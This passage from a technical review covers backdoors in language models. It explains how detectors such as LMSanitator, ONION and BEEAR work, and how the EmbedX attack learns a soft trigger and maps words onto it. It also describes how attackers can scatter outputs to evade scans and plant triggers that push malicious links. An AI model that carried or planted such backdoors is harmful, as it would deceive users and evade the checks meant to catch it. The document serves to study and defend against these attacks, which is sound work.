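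Two methods from 2022 keep the search closer to real words. *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* (2022) presents DBS, which gives every word $k$ a score $s_k$ and inserts a weighted average of the word embeddings $e_k$:

$$e = \sum_k w_k\, e_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}.$$

BadPrompt blends its candidate triggers in much the same way. The temperature $T$ controls how close the blend is to a single word. At a temperature of 1, scores of 2 and 1 give the same blend as in the BadPrompt example. At 0.1, the higher-scoring word has a weight of 0.99995, so the result is practically a real word. But low temperatures also give the error many steep peaks, and gradient descent gets stuck on words that don't activate the backdoor. DBS therefore lowers the temperature during the search, and it uses the fact that a wrong stopping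 point is easy to recognise.

In *PICCOLO* (2022), Liu, Shen and colleagues replace the model's tokeniser with an equivalent that gradients can pass through, then search for a probability distribution over whole words. They check whether the model is suspiciously sensitive to the words they find, and don't try to recover the exact trigger. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoor detection, the tests of PICCOLO covered 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored.

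Even a successful search can turn up a word that isn't a backdoor trigger. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes any well-trained model towards "positive". A defender has to exclude such words before concluding that a model has a backdoor.

Both methods look for an input that leads to one label, but a backdoor tied to an output vector has no label until a user adds a classifier. Wei and colleagues used Shen and colleagues' attack to plant six backdoors in each of 12 models, trained a news classifier on top of each model, and ran PICCOLO 20 times per model. Only eight of the 240 runs converged, and none found a true trigger. This wasn't the complete method, because they had to leave out PICCOLO's sensitivity check, which is designed for backdoors in the classifier. However, that check only tests words the search has already found, so it couldn't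 have made up for how rarely the search found any.

### Two observations and a search

LMSanitator inserts seven trainable vectors at a random place in the embedded text and adjusts them by gradient descent while keeping the model frozen. If the search succeeds, the vectors act as a soft trigger, so the defender doesn't need to identify the word the attacker used as a trigger.

The search needs some sign of success other than a label. To find one, Wei and colleagues took a film review and inserted either a trigger or one of 200 other words. With the other words, the output vectors stayed close together. With a trigger, the output moved far away. The search therefore tries to increase the distance between the output with the inserted vectors, $F(x)$, and the output of an unchanged copy of the model, $F_0(x)$:

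$$L_D = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\, \text{MSE}\big(F(x), F_0(x)\big),$$

where MSE is the average squared difference between matching numbers. In the earlier example with two-number outputs, a review at $(2.1, 0.4)$ moved to $(-3, 3)$ when it contained the trigger, and the MSE between these points is 16.4. A harmless word that moved the review to $(2.0, 0.5)$ would give only 0.01.

Distance alone isn't enough, because unusual input vectors can also push a clean model's outputs far from normal, though they don't push all the outputs to the same place. When Wei and colleagues inserted one trigger into 200 different reviews, the previously scattered outputs gathered at almost a single point. The search therefore also rewards outputs that are similar across texts.

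It measures this with entropy, calculated across the texts for each position of the output vector. If one position has the values 1, 1, 1 and 1 for four texts, converting them into shares that add up to one gives 0.25 each and an entropy of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, the highest possible. Values of 3, 2, 0 and −1 give unequal shares and an entropy of 0.77 (with softmax, the usual conversion, which Wei and colleagues don't specify). The search adds the negative of the average entropy to $L_D$ and minimises the total. It processes 32 texts at once, so the highest possible entropy is $\ln 32 \approx 3.466$. The usual threshold for accepting a candidate is 3.446, which requires nearly identical outputs.

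For most values of the inserted vectors, small changes hardly affect this total, so the gradient gives the search little direction. When RoBERTa-large had only one planted vector, a basic version of the search found it about once in 20 attempts. LMSanitator therefore restarts the search many times from different tokens and adds a term to the total that is meant to steer the search away from vectors it has already found. On BERT, it found three different vectors in 53 attempts with this term, but only two in 1,000 attempts without it.

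The published formula for this term is puzzling because it increases the distance to the *farthest* vector found so far. Once the search has found two opposite vectors, the formula would reward returning to one of them. The program may use the nearest vector instead.

Two filters then remove false candidates. One rejects input vectors containing numbers outside the range found in the model's own embedding table. The other rejects candidates whose outputs remain too varied. If any candidate is left after 30 attempts, LMSanitator flags the model.

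### How many backdoors it found

Wei and colleagues scanned 480 clean and 480 backdoored models, all versions of BERT and RoBERTa, and classified 92.8% correctly. They flagged 29 clean models by mistake and missed 40 backdoored ones. RoBERTa-large accounted for 27 of the 40 misses. The type of attack also mattered:

| Attack | Backdoored models missed, out of 120 |
|---|---:|
| BToP, at the blank | 1 |
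| Shen and colleagues, classification token | 2 |
| NeuBA | 18 |
| Shen and colleagues, every token | 19 |

For each model type, Wei and colleagues first built five backdoored models and used them to set the thresholds that these results depend on.

A false alarm rate of 6% is also a problem if backdoors are rare. If one model in 1,000 has such a backdoor, scanning all 1,000 would produce about 60 false alarms and probably one correct alarm. A flag doesn't prove an attack, but it is a good reason to choose another model when many are available.

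To find as many vectors as possible in a model already known to have a backdoor, Wei and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts instead of 30. Across 42 models of 12 types, they recovered 239 of the 252 planted vectors. They would still have found 228 if they had stopped after 200 attempts in a row without a new vector. They also tested the two published NeuBA models, which are a somewhat more independent test because another team built them, and recovered all six vectors from the RoBERTa model and five of six from the BERT model. On one graphics card, the full search took about three and a half hours for the base version of BERT and up to a day for the slowest model.

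The search also returned vectors that nobody had planted. At least one was a combination of two planted vectors, and it gave nearly the same output as inserting both triggers into a text. The extra vectors mean that the number of vectors found isn't the number of triggers, but they don't affect whether the model has a backdoor.

### Why a frozen model keeps its backdoor

When a user retrains a whole model, the connection between the trigger and its output vector gradually weakens, even though the user's texts almost never contain the trigger. This happens because the weights that form the connection are also used for the user's task, so training changes them. Prompt tuning leaves those weights as the attacker set them, and since no training example contains the trigger, the prompt isn't trained to counteract it.

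Wei and colleagues observed the fading under full retraining when they tested Shen and colleagues' attack on RoBERTa with between 2,000 and 12,000 news articles. With 6,000 articles, the outputs for triggered texts were still close to the attacker's vector in the prompt-tuned model but far from it in the retrained one. *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (2024), which presents a rival attack, also lists loss of strength after retraining among the weaknesses of earlier attacks.

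The fading began with less data than in Shen and colleagues' own experiments. The two teams used different models, tasks and measures, so no single amount of data makes a downloaded model safe.

Freezing the model's weights doesn't guarantee that the attack succeeds. Wei and colleagues tested soft prompts with trained vectors only at the input and others with trained vectors at every attention layer. The success rate exceeded 99% in 20 of 24 combinations of task and model with the input-only prompts, but in only 19 of 48 with the deeper prompts. One attack using the deeper prompts succeeded just 18.8% of the time on restaurant reviews with BERT-large. The extra vectors may change how the later layers respond to the trigger, but the difference could also come from the attacks, because Wei and colleagues tested BToP only with the input-only prompts and the other attacks only with the deeper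 ones.

### Checking inputs with a sign test

The backdoor's persistence also helps the defender, because a vector recovered before prompt tuning is still valid afterwards. A user who wants to keep a suspicious model can check whether each output matches a recovered vector.

LMSanitator compares only the signs of the numbers in an output and a recovered vector. For example, if the recovered vector begins $(0.5, 0.1, -0.7)$, an output that begins $(2.0, -0.3, -0.1)$ matches two of its first three signs. If more than 80% of all the signs match, LMSanitator flags the text as containing a trigger. It then deletes one word at a time, then two neighbouring words, and so on until the match disappears, and classifies the remaining text. Checking outputs slowed the models down by about 11%, whereas running every text through the model a second time would roughly double the work.

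Wei and colleagues estimate the risk of false alarms by assuming that the signs of a clean output are random. The base versions of BERT and RoBERTa have 768 numbers in an output vector. If each sign matches with probability 0.5, the number of matches has mean and standard deviation

$$768 \times 0.5 = 384, \qquad \sqrt{768 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 13.9.$$

The threshold is $0.8 \times 768 \approx 614$ matches, which is 230 matches, or 16.6 standard deviations, above the mean. Wei and colleagues put the chance of a clean text reaching it at about $10^{-66}$.

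That figure is much too optimistic, because the numbers in a real output vector are correlated. Suppose the 768 signs came in 48 groups of 16, and all the signs in a group always agreed. Only 48 signs would then be independent, and the number of matching groups would have a mean of 24 and a standard deviation of about 3.5. The 80% threshold would be just over four standard deviations above the mean instead of 16.6.

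Real outputs don't have random signs. Zhao and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.64 between the outputs of different texts in a clean BERT, while vectors with random signs would have a cosine close to zero. If the pattern these outputs share happens to resemble the attacker's vector, many clean texts will match it well at once. Wei and colleagues describe clean texts as typically matching below 70%. With random signs, almost all clean texts would match between 45% and 55%, and a 70% match would be 11 standard deviations above the mean.

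They also consider an attacker who knows the typical signs and chooses a vector to fit them, so that each sign matches with probability 0.75. The mean is then 576, the threshold is only 3.2 standard deviations away, and about one clean text in 2,000 causes a false alarm. This calculation still treats the signs as independent, so the real rate could be higher.

The better evidence comes from experiments, in which texts with a trigger usually matched above 90%, leaving a clear gap around the threshold. In four cases that Wei and colleagues examined closely, the defence changed clean accuracy by between −0.6 and +0.5 percentage points. Xu and colleagues had used a filter that deletes words GPT-2 rated as improbable. In the same four cases, that filter lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 points on average and stopped fewer attacks.

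The defence reduced the attack success rate to below 5% in 50 of the 72 combinations of task, model and attack, including 40 where it fell below 1%. The rate remained above 15% in five, including NeuBA on restaurant reviews with BERT, where it fell only from 81% to 37%. These figures are a best case for the monitoring, because Wei and colleagues added by hand any planted vectors that the search had missed. A real defender wouldn't have those vectors and could miss the triggers that use them.

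### Attackers who know the method

An attacker who knows about LMSanitator can try to make either of the two observations it relies on no longer hold. Wei and colleagues tried this themselves on RoBERTa. To keep the outputs of triggered texts from collapsing to a single point, they trained the backdoor to scatter them. The table shows what happened to Shen and colleagues' attack on news articles as they increased the scattering. An attack counts as successful if the label is wrong, and as controlled if the trigger also produces the expected label.

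| Scattering | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Controlled success | Models detected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Weakest | 92% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Weak | 90% | 99% | 97% | 100% |
| Medium | 89% | 78% | 38% | 50% |
| Strong | 88% | 41% | 18% | 3% |
| Strongest | 85% | 21% | 10% | 0% |

An attacker who wants a particular label, such as a spammer trying to pass a filter, can hide the backdoor only by giving up most of its effect. The defense is weaker against an attacker who only wants the model to make errors, because with medium scattering the triggers still caused errors in 78% of texts while half of the models passed the scan.

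Keeping the triggered outputs close to ordinary ones, which undermines the observation about distance, had a similar effect on Shen and colleagues' attack. When LMSanitator detected only 60% of the models, the attack's success rate had fallen to 40%. BToP remained more effective. Under the strongest pressure tested to keep the outputs close, it still caused errors in 84% of texts and controlled the label in 61%, with unchanged clean accuracy, and LMSanitator missed 23% of the models.

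A simpler option is to plant fewer vectors, which gives the search fewer targets. With a single vector, LMSanitator still found at least 97% of the backdoors in three of the four models, but only 77% to 80% in RoBERTa-large. The RoBERTa-large result is about what the success rate of one in 20 mentioned above would predict. If 30 attempts are independent, they all fail with probability $0.95^{30} \approx 0.21$, so more attempts should help. Planting a single vector also has a drawback for the attacker, since it may land on the wrong label.

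### Later tests and the limits of the method

In *Patronus*, Zhao and colleagues object that retraining shifts a model's outputs, so vectors recovered beforehand no longer match. This is a fair objection to monitoring a retrained model, but Wei and colleagues designed the monitoring for frozen models. The objection also doesn't apply to scanning the downloaded file before any training.

Zhao and colleagues return to searching for words, because a trigger word stays the same however much the weights change. They search for eight words at once and, like AutoPrompt, use gradients to estimate which swaps will help. They judge success by Wei and colleagues' two observations and a third criterion, that different triggers should lead to outputs far from each other. They found at least one trigger in 435 of 436 backdoored models. PICCOLO's search was therefore probably difficult both because text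 is discrete and because it looked for a label instead of a collapse in the outputs.

In a comparison on 180 models, *Patronus* recovered 99% to 100% of single-token triggers, and LMSanitator recovered 90% to 93%. For words that the tokeniser splits into pieces, *Patronus* recovered 77% to 86% and LMSanitator 61% to 76%. The comparison is weak evidence of which method is better, because Zhao and colleagues had rebuilt LMSanitator to search for words, a step that the original avoids. They also report no false alarms on 15 clean models, but with so few models the true rate could be as high as 18%.

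Both methods assume that each trigger leads to roughly the same output whatever the text. Scanning a downloaded model with either method wouldn't reveal a poisoned prompt, since the backdoor isn't in the model. Triggers that aren't words are also a difficulty. *SynGhost* (2024) describes an attack that ties sentence structures to a model's internal representations, and seven vectors inserted at one place may be unable to imitate one of these structures.

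Wei and colleagues tested only BERT and related models, which people mostly use to classify or label text. Zhao and colleagues added a small test on GPT-Neo, a text-generating model with 1.3 billion parameters, but used it as a classifier. Their criteria distinguished real triggers from ordinary words with 95.3% accuracy. In a model that writes free text, a backdoor can target a sentence rather than a vector. BAIT, a scanner described in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), searches for that sentence instead of the trigger.

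## A learned vector as the trigger, 2025

LMSanitator searches for input vectors that activate an existing backdoor. In EmbedX, the attack behind the "truck" and "lorry" example, Yan and colleagues start by learning a vector to use as the trigger.

The attack has two forerunners. In 2021, Yang and colleagues planted a backdoor by changing only one word's embedding. In 2024, Schwinn and colleagues inserted learned vectors into the prompts of open models to get past their safety training. Those vectors needed no backdoor, but the attacker had to supply them directly and learn new ones for each prompt.

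### Three stages

In the first stage, the attacker leaves the model frozen, inserts a random vector $\varphi$ into embedded prompts, and adjusts it by gradient descent. Slightly simplified, the error for a prompt $x$ is

$$L\big(M(E(x)\oplus\varphi),\,y_t\big)+\max(d-\varepsilon,\,0)+R.$$

Here $E(x)$ is the embedded prompt, $E(x)\oplus\varphi$ is the same prompt with the vector inserted, and $y_t$ is the attacker's chosen answer. The first term falls as the model becomes more likely to give that answer. The second term rises when the insertion shifts the prompt's embeddings by a distance $d$ greater than the limit $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, a shift of 0.08 adds nothing to the error and a shift of 0.3 adds 0.2. The term $R$ is large if slight changes to $\varphi$ change the model's output, so training tends to produce a vector whose close neighbours also work.

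In the second stage, the attacker plants the backdoor by training the model with the usual two-part objective, except that the poisoned samples contain $\varphi$ instead of a word. No typed word can activate the backdoor yet. Extra terms in the objective keep poisoned prompts similar to clean ones in the model's hidden layers, to make the backdoor harder to detect.

In the third stage, the attacker picks a word with embedding $e_0$ and moves it towards $\varphi$, while a penalty keeps it from straying too far from where it started. If both terms are squared distances, the new embedding $e$ minimises

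$$\|e-\varphi\|^2+\lambda\,\|e-e_0\|^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad e=\frac{\varphi+\lambda e_0}{1+\lambda}.$$

A larger $\lambda$ keeps the word closer to its old position. The attacker can repeat this step for any number of words, all of which then activate the same backdoor.

### The geometry in two dimensions

Real embeddings have thousands of numbers, but this example uses two so that they can be plotted. Suppose $\varphi$ lies at $(2, 2)$ and the model gives the attacker's answer for any vector within 0.5 of it. With $\lambda = 0.25$, mapping a word moves it four fifths of the way to $\varphi$. The attacker maps "truck" and "lorry" but not the other two words.

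| Word | Old embedding | New embedding | Distance from $\varphi$ | Activates? |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| truck | (1.0, 0.5) | (1.80, 1.70) | 0.36 | Yes |
| lorry | (1.2, 0.4) | (1.84, 1.68) | 0.36 | Yes |
| van | (1.1, 0.7) | unchanged | 1.58 | No |
| violin | (2.5, 2.4) | unchanged | 0.64 | No |

Both mapped words end up inside the circle, though neither reaches $\varphi$. "Van" has a similar meaning but stays outside, because it is close only to where those two words were before the mapping. "Violin" is unrelated to vehicles but lies just outside the circle, and it would also activate the backdoor if the radius were 0.7.

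Yan and colleagues confirm that mapped words don't match the soft trigger exactly. Three mapped words still activated the backdoor 96% to 96.5% of the time without the term $R$, and 100% of the time with it, so a region around the vector must also activate the backdoor. They didn't measure this region or report the distance between the vector and the mapped words, which would give a rough idea of its size.

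The soft trigger's reported distance from three ordinary tokens in a prompt was 0.57 to 0.72 without a limit on the shift, and only 0.10 to 0.15 with one. The limit makes the vector look more like a normal embedding. But if the region that activates the backdoor were round, a radius much above 0.10 would include one of those tokens. The real region need not be round, and the clean half of the training should bend it away from words that are common in the training data, though less so from rarer words.

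Word triggers seem to have such regions too. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model to misclassify texts containing "James Bond". The full trigger worked 87% of the time and "James" alone 43%, compared with about 20% for a name that wasn't a trigger. "Jim Bond" and "James Bind" also worked, though less often than the original. When the attacker trained additional triggers chosen from the phrases closest to "James Bond" in the embedding space, the rate for "James" alone rose to 71%. With more distant phrases, it stayed at 43%.

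Triggers that lie close together can therefore widen each other's region if the model trains on them. The words in EmbedX can't have this effect, because the attacker moves them only after training. The region's width also depends on the model. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested fragments of a five-token trigger on three families of backdoored models. In the smallest model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, while Phi-4-mini models responded much less to fragments. Some models also responded to triggers with a similar meaning. The results showed no clear pattern by model size, so one can't infer one model's region from another's.

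### Why a new word takes less than a second

The third stage is fast because it only compares two vectors and changes one row of the embedding table. Its objective doesn't include the model's output, so no text has to go through the model. To teach a model a new trigger word by retraining, an attacker instead has to run many clean and poisoned texts through billions of parameters and compute a gradient each time.

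Yan and colleagues compared EmbedX with CBA, which requires two trigger words in different places, and with BadNets, a standard attack that adds a trigger word to some training texts and changes their answers. All three attacks succeeded 100% of the time on film reviews (SST-2) with BLOOM-7B.

| Attack | Clean accuracy, first trigger | Time for first trigger, "mn" | Time to add "gogle" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
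| BadNets | 92.5% | 4,102 s | 428 s |
| CBA | 96.2% | 4,974 s | 1,360 s |
| EmbedX | 96.0% | 4,287 s | 0.55 s |

EmbedX saves no time on the first trigger, which takes over an hour. In Yan and colleagues' tables, it adds further trigger words about 240 to 3,600 times faster than other attacks, depending on the task and the attack compared, though they describe the speedup as thousands of times.

The speed comes from editing the embedding table and doesn't depend on a learned vector. Someone with an ordinary backdoor on "mn" could copy the embedding of "mn" into the row for another word. The model would then receive the same vector for both words, so either one would trigger the backdoor. Yan and colleagues didn't compare EmbedX with this simpler method, so their timings don't show that a soft trigger is better than an ordinary word for this purpose.

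They also found that when they retrained a model on new trigger words using the older attacks, the success rate of the original words fell by about 10% to 40%, while EmbedX's stayed high. But the drop seems to come from training on one trigger after another. When Sivapiromrat and colleagues trained three triggers together, each worked about as well as when it was the only one. An attacker who knows all the words in advance can include them in a single training run.

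Adding a word means editing the model file, so a provider who publishes a model must do it before users download their copies. A provider who runs the model as an online service can add a word at any time, so a method that takes half a second is more clearly useful to them.

Yan and colleagues describe each trigger word as having one embedding, but tokenisers usually split misspellings such as "gogle" and "appple" into pieces, and they don't explain how they handle this. Changing the embeddings of these pieces would affect every other word that contains them. An attacker could avoid this by adding the misspelling to the vocabulary as a new token, but would then have to change the tokeniser as well.

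### How well the trigger works

Yan and colleagues tested EmbedX on BLOOM-7B, LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Gemma2-9B. Four of their five datasets are for classification: two sets of film reviews, one of hateful and normal tweets, and one of messages expressing six emotions. The attacker wants the model to answer "negative" for the reviews, "hateful" for the tweets and "anger" for the messages. The fifth dataset, Alpaca, contains general instructions, and the attacker wants the model to tell users to click a malicious link.

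They mapped three words in turn for each classification task. The attack success rate was 100% in all 48 combinations of task, model and word. Clean accuracy was between 89.2% and 98.0%, usually higher than with BadNets and about the same as with CBA. They don't report the accuracy of models without a backdoor on these tasks, so it is unclear how much the attack reduced accuracy.

EmbedX also needed fewer poisoned samples than CBA. On the emotion task, with 1% of the training data poisoned, EmbedX succeeded more than 90% of the time, compared with about 50% for CBA. To reach a 100% success rate on all models, EmbedX needed 3% of the data to be poisoned, while CBA needed 10%.

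Words in other languages also worked as triggers. Yan and colleagues translated 500 of the emotional messages into five languages and mapped words from each language to the same vector. The success rate for BLOOM and LLaMA2 was at least 96.4% in all six languages, including English. One would expect this if the backdoor responds to the vector, which is the model's only information about which word the user typed.

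Some of this success may not be due to the backdoor. The first stage searches for a vector that pushes the unmodified model towards the attacker's answer. Yan and colleagues don't report how often that vector works before the second stage, so the backdoor's own contribution is unknown. In the closest available comparison, Schwinn and colleagues' method, which leaves the model unchanged, succeeded 90.5% of the time and EmbedX succeeded 99.0% of the time. But Schwinn and colleagues' method learns a separate vector for each prompt, so a single vector for all prompts would probably do worse on an unmodified model.

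The evidence that the backdoor survives later training is weaker than Yan and colleagues suggest. After further training on 3,000 samples, the trigger still worked 87% of the time, which they describe as strong robustness. But clean accuracy had by then fallen from 96% to 48%, and even lower for the other two attacks, so a user would discard the model. Only the training on 1,000 samples resembles retraining that someone would want to do. After it, clean accuracy was still 96% and the trigger always worked.

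### Optimised and random vectors

Yan and colleagues tested whether learning the vector matters by replacing it with a random one and retraining the backdoor with 5% of the data poisoned.

| Model and task | Random: clean accuracy | Random: attack success | Optimised: clean accuracy | Optimised: attack success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BLOOM, SST-2 | 11.5% | 100% | 95.0% | 100% |
| BLOOM, IMDB | 45.0% | 95.0% | 94.0% | 100% |
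| BLOOM, tweets | 55.0% | 100% | 89.2% | 100% |
| BLOOM, emotions | 83.0% | 18.5% | 87.5% | 100% |
| LLaMA2, SST-2 | 81.5% | 100% | 95.6% | 100% |
| LLaMA2, IMDB | 49.0% | 88.5% | 95.0% | 100% |
| LLaMA2, tweets | 49.0% | 100% | 89.0% | 100% |
| LLaMA2, emotions | 81.0% | 32.5% | 89.6% | 100% |

The first row shows that a high success rate proves little by itself. The random vector activated the backdoor every time, just like the optimised one, but BLOOM was wrong on almost nine out of ten ordinary reviews. A model that always answered "negative" would be right about half the time, so BLOOM must also have failed on many negative reviews. These models generate their answers as text, so perhaps it wrote something that was neither label.

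The random vector barely worked as a trigger on the emotion task, though the same kind of trigger had ruined the model on another task. BLOOM still classified most messages correctly, but it gave the attacker's answer to only 18.5% of the messages with the vector, close to the one in six expected from guessing among six labels.

The optimised vector clearly outperformed this random one, but an attacker doesn't necessarily need an optimised vector. BadNets used the embedding of "mn", which wasn't optimised for an attack either, and achieved 100% success and 92.5% clean accuracy on BLOOM. Yan and colleagues don't say how they chose the random vector, but it must have had some other disadvantage. For example, it may have been much longer than a normal embedding, or the training may not have suited it.

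BadNets is therefore the more informative comparison. On SST-2 with BLOOM, EmbedX's clean accuracy was 3.5 points higher than that of BadNets, and their success rates were the same. On the emotion task, EmbedX's success rate was 4 points higher and its clean accuracy was 9 points higher. These differences can't be attributed entirely to the learned vector, because EmbedX's second stage also trains the model differently.

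### What a false triggered rate of 1% covers

Yan and colleagues measured false activation only on Alpaca, with LLaMA3-8B. They added ten common words one after another, including "lorry", "truck", "debug" and "dataset". The comparison includes Sleeper Agent, an attack based on Hubinger and colleagues' 2024 work on backdoors that persist through safety training.

| Attack | Attack success | False triggered rate, "lorry" | False triggered rate, other nine words |
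|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sleeper Agent | 91–100% | 81% | 18–86% |
| CBA | 94–100% | 16% | 0–2% |
| EmbedX | 98–99% | 1% | 1% |

EmbedX did much better than Sleeper Agent. It beat CBA by a wide margin on the first word, but the two were about equal on the other nine.

The meaning of these rates depends on the inputs used to compute them. Yang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues used near misses, which are prompts containing something similar to the trigger. Yan and colleagues use the same name for the share of prompts without the trigger that produce the attacker's output. They don't specify whether those prompts were near misses or ordinary instructions.

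Sleeper Agent's results are hard to explain if its test prompts were ordinary instructions. A model that recommended a malicious link in response to 81% of normal prompts would be useless, and 95% of its training examples would have trained it not to. It seems more likely that the prompts contained near misses. Readers would then need to know which near misses EmbedX was tested on, since part of a trigger phrase is a very different test from a vector slightly off the soft trigger.

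Even 1% is not obviously low for this task. A clean film-review classifier sometimes outputs "negative" by mistake, but a clean model would almost never output the attacker's sentence about a link, so nearly all of the 1% must come from the backdoor. The estimate may also be imprecise. Almost all the rates in the comparison are whole percentages, so Yan and colleagues either rounded them or used only about 100 prompts. If they used 100, one activation would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

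The larger gap is that this definition of a false activation excludes innocent uses of the trigger words. Someone who asks how much a pickup truck can carry has typed the trigger, so a malicious link in the answer doesn't count. The false activation rate can therefore stay at 1% no matter how common the mapped words are, and it did stay at 1% as their number rose from one to ten.

Suppose each of the ten words appears in one prompt in 1,000, independently of the others. The share of prompts with at least one of them is

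$$1-0.999^{10}\approx 1\%.$$

If the words work 98% of the time, a million prompts would lead to about 9,800 activations by people who don't know about the backdoor, in addition to the false activations already counted in the 1% rate. Adding words takes the attacker almost no computing time, but each common word makes the backdoor more likely to attract attention.

Whether accidental activation is a drawback depends on what the attacker wants. Yan and colleagues designed EmbedX to reach users with different vocabularies, and an attacker who wants as many people as possible to see a link would welcome users who trigger the backdoor by accident. But if accidental activation is a problem, as they argue it is for "truck", mapping "lorry" to the same backdoor extends the problem to British users.

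### The missing test

The published results are mixed on whether innocent uses activate the backdoor. When Yan and colleagues inserted the soft trigger at random places in the instruction or the input, it worked at least 98% of the time on all four models. A mapped word in the middle of a user's sentence should therefore be enough to activate the backdoor.

Their results on IMDB suggest otherwise. One of the words they mapped there was "done", which reviewers use often. If 5% of favourable reviews contained it and the backdoor turned each of them negative, accuracy on a balanced test set would fall by about 2.5 percentage points. But on every model, accuracy was the same before and after they mapped "done", to a tenth of a point. EmbedX's accuracy never changed when they added a word, on any task or model.

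There are at least three possible explanations. They may have measured accuracy once and reused the figure, tested on reviews that didn't contain the word, or changed the embedding of only one form of the word. Many tokenisers use separate tokens, each with its own embedding, for "done" at the start of a text, "done" after a space, and "Done". If the attacker changes only one of these embeddings, most natural uses of the word won't activate the backdoor, and the attack will be less conspicuous and less reliable than the reported results suggest.

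A direct test would use real prompts that happen to contain the mapped words, with at least a few hundred for each word. Researchers would run them through a model without a backdoor, the model after the second stage, and the finished model. The second-stage model has the backdoor but still has the original embeddings, so any difference between it and the finished model must come from the mapping. The test would also include prompts with other forms of each word, unmapped synonyms, and the unmapped tokens closest to the soft trigger, such as "violin" in the example above.

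The size of the region is easy to measure for anyone with the model and the vector. A researcher can move an ordinary embedding towards the soft trigger in small steps,

$$e(s)=(1-s)\,e_0+s\,\varphi, \qquad 0\le s\le 1,$$

and record the attack success rate at each step. If the backdoor activates only when $s$ is close to 1, unmapped words are probably safe and the attacker has to move each trigger word almost all the way. If it already activates at 0.5, some words that nobody mapped may activate it too.

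## Detecting and removing embedding-based backdoors, 2024 to 2026

Only someone who has the soft trigger can measure the region around it. A defender without it has to look for traces that a backdoor leaves in the user's text, the embeddings, the model's hidden layers or its answers.

Defenders use these traces in different ways. LMSanitator's scan tries to detect a backdoored model before anyone uses it. A filter flags suspicious inputs, or single words in them, while the model is running. A removal method changes the model's weights so that the trigger stops working, usually without determining whether the model had a backdoor. A method can be good at one of these tasks and useless for the others.

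### Odd words

The easiest trace to look for is a word that doesn't fit. ONION, a filter that Qi and colleagues published in 2021, relies on the GPT-2 test described earlier, in which deleting a trigger word makes a text less surprising. As *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) explains, its score for word $i$ is the perplexity (the measure of surprise) of the full text, $p_0$, minus that of the text without the word, $p_i$:

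$$f_i = p_0 - p_i.$$

Suppose "I would highly recommend this cf" has a perplexity of 300, which falls to 60 without "cf" and to 280 without "highly". The words' scores are these drops, 240 and 20. With a threshold of 100, ONION deletes only "cf" and passes the rest to the model, which keeps its backdoor. The filter also relies on the trigger being out of place, and *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023) found that it missed most triggers that kept the sentence's structure intact.

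Yan and colleagues tested a simplified version on EmbedX. It deletes every word whose removal lowers the text's perplexity at all, so the defender needs no extra data to set a threshold. They measured how well it flags inputs and counted a false alarm when it would delete more than three words from a text without a trigger.

| Dataset | Triggered inputs detected | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|
| SST-2 film reviews | 54.2% | 15.8% |
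| IMDB film reviews | 50.3% | 20.6% |
| Tweets | 69.3% | 11.2% |
| Emotion messages | 73.7% | 19.4% |
| Alpaca instructions | 18.2% | 11.5% |

The detection rates mostly reflect the choice of mapped words. On Emotion these were rare or misspelled, such as "quixotic" and "facbok", while on Alpaca they were common, such as "truck". The filter's input is the text alone, without the soft trigger, so it should perform equally well against an ordinary backdoor that uses the same words.

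The filter's false alarms make it impractical even on Emotion, where it detects the most triggers. If 100 of 100,000 messages contained the trigger, the filter would flag 74 of them at the Emotion rates, along with about 19,400 harmless messages, so fewer than one flag in 250 would be correct. Deleting words from harmless messages also reduces the model's accuracy, which fell by around 25% in the test with "quixotic".

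These false alarms come from the simplified version of ONION, which deletes a word with a score of 20 that the original would ignore. A fair test would have set a threshold on clean texts and then reported both rates.

### Unusual embedding vectors

A defender with access to the model can also inspect its token embeddings. Yan and colleagues computed the variance within each token's embedding and removed tokens whose variance was far from typical. This cut EmbedX's success rate from 100% to between 72% and 86%, depending on the dataset, and lowered clean accuracy by at most three percentage points. They did not measure how many harmless inputs lost a token.

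Variance is a crude summary of a vector because vectors that point in different directions can have the same variance. For example, $(1,-1,1,-1)$ and $(1,1,-1,-1)$ are at right angles, but both have a variance of 1. A soft trigger with an ordinary variance therefore passes the check whatever its direction, and EmbedX's first stage already limits how unusual the trigger looks.

The models in these experiments are modified versions of public ones, so a defender may be able to check for a backdoor more directly by subtracting the public model's embedding table from the suspect model's and looking for rows that changed much more than the rest. Yan and colleagues didn't try this. It would work best if the provider had made no other changes to the table, since normal retraining can change many rows a little.

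TextGuard is a defence for people who train their own classifier, so it can't help someone who downloads a finished model. It divides the words of each text among several classifiers and takes a majority vote, so one trigger word should reach only a minority of them. In tests against TextGuard, EmbedX still succeeded 62% of the time with one mapped word and every time with three.

### A shared drift in the hidden layers

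In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran prompts through several backdoored models, with and without each model's trigger, and compared the hidden vectors at the ninth of 32 layers. Within each model, the trigger moved the vectors in roughly the same direction regardless of the prompt. This held for triggers of 2 to 12 tokens, at the start or the end of the prompt, and for several ways of planting the backdoor.

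A defender can therefore look for the drift and ignore the trigger that causes it. BEEAR does this in four steps:

1. The defender collects harmful requests, each with an answer the model should give (a refusal) and one it shouldn't (such as "Sure"), along with some ordinary questions and good answers.
2. With the model frozen, gradient descent looks for one shift $\delta$, shared by all the requests, that makes the unwanted answers likely and the refusals unlikely. BEEAR adds this shift to the hidden vectors of the last few tokens.
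3. With the shift held fixed, the defender trains the model to refuse anyway, and to keep answering ordinary questions well.
4. The defender repeats the second and third steps, because a different shift may work on the changed model, and stops when the model's score on a test of helpfulness settles.

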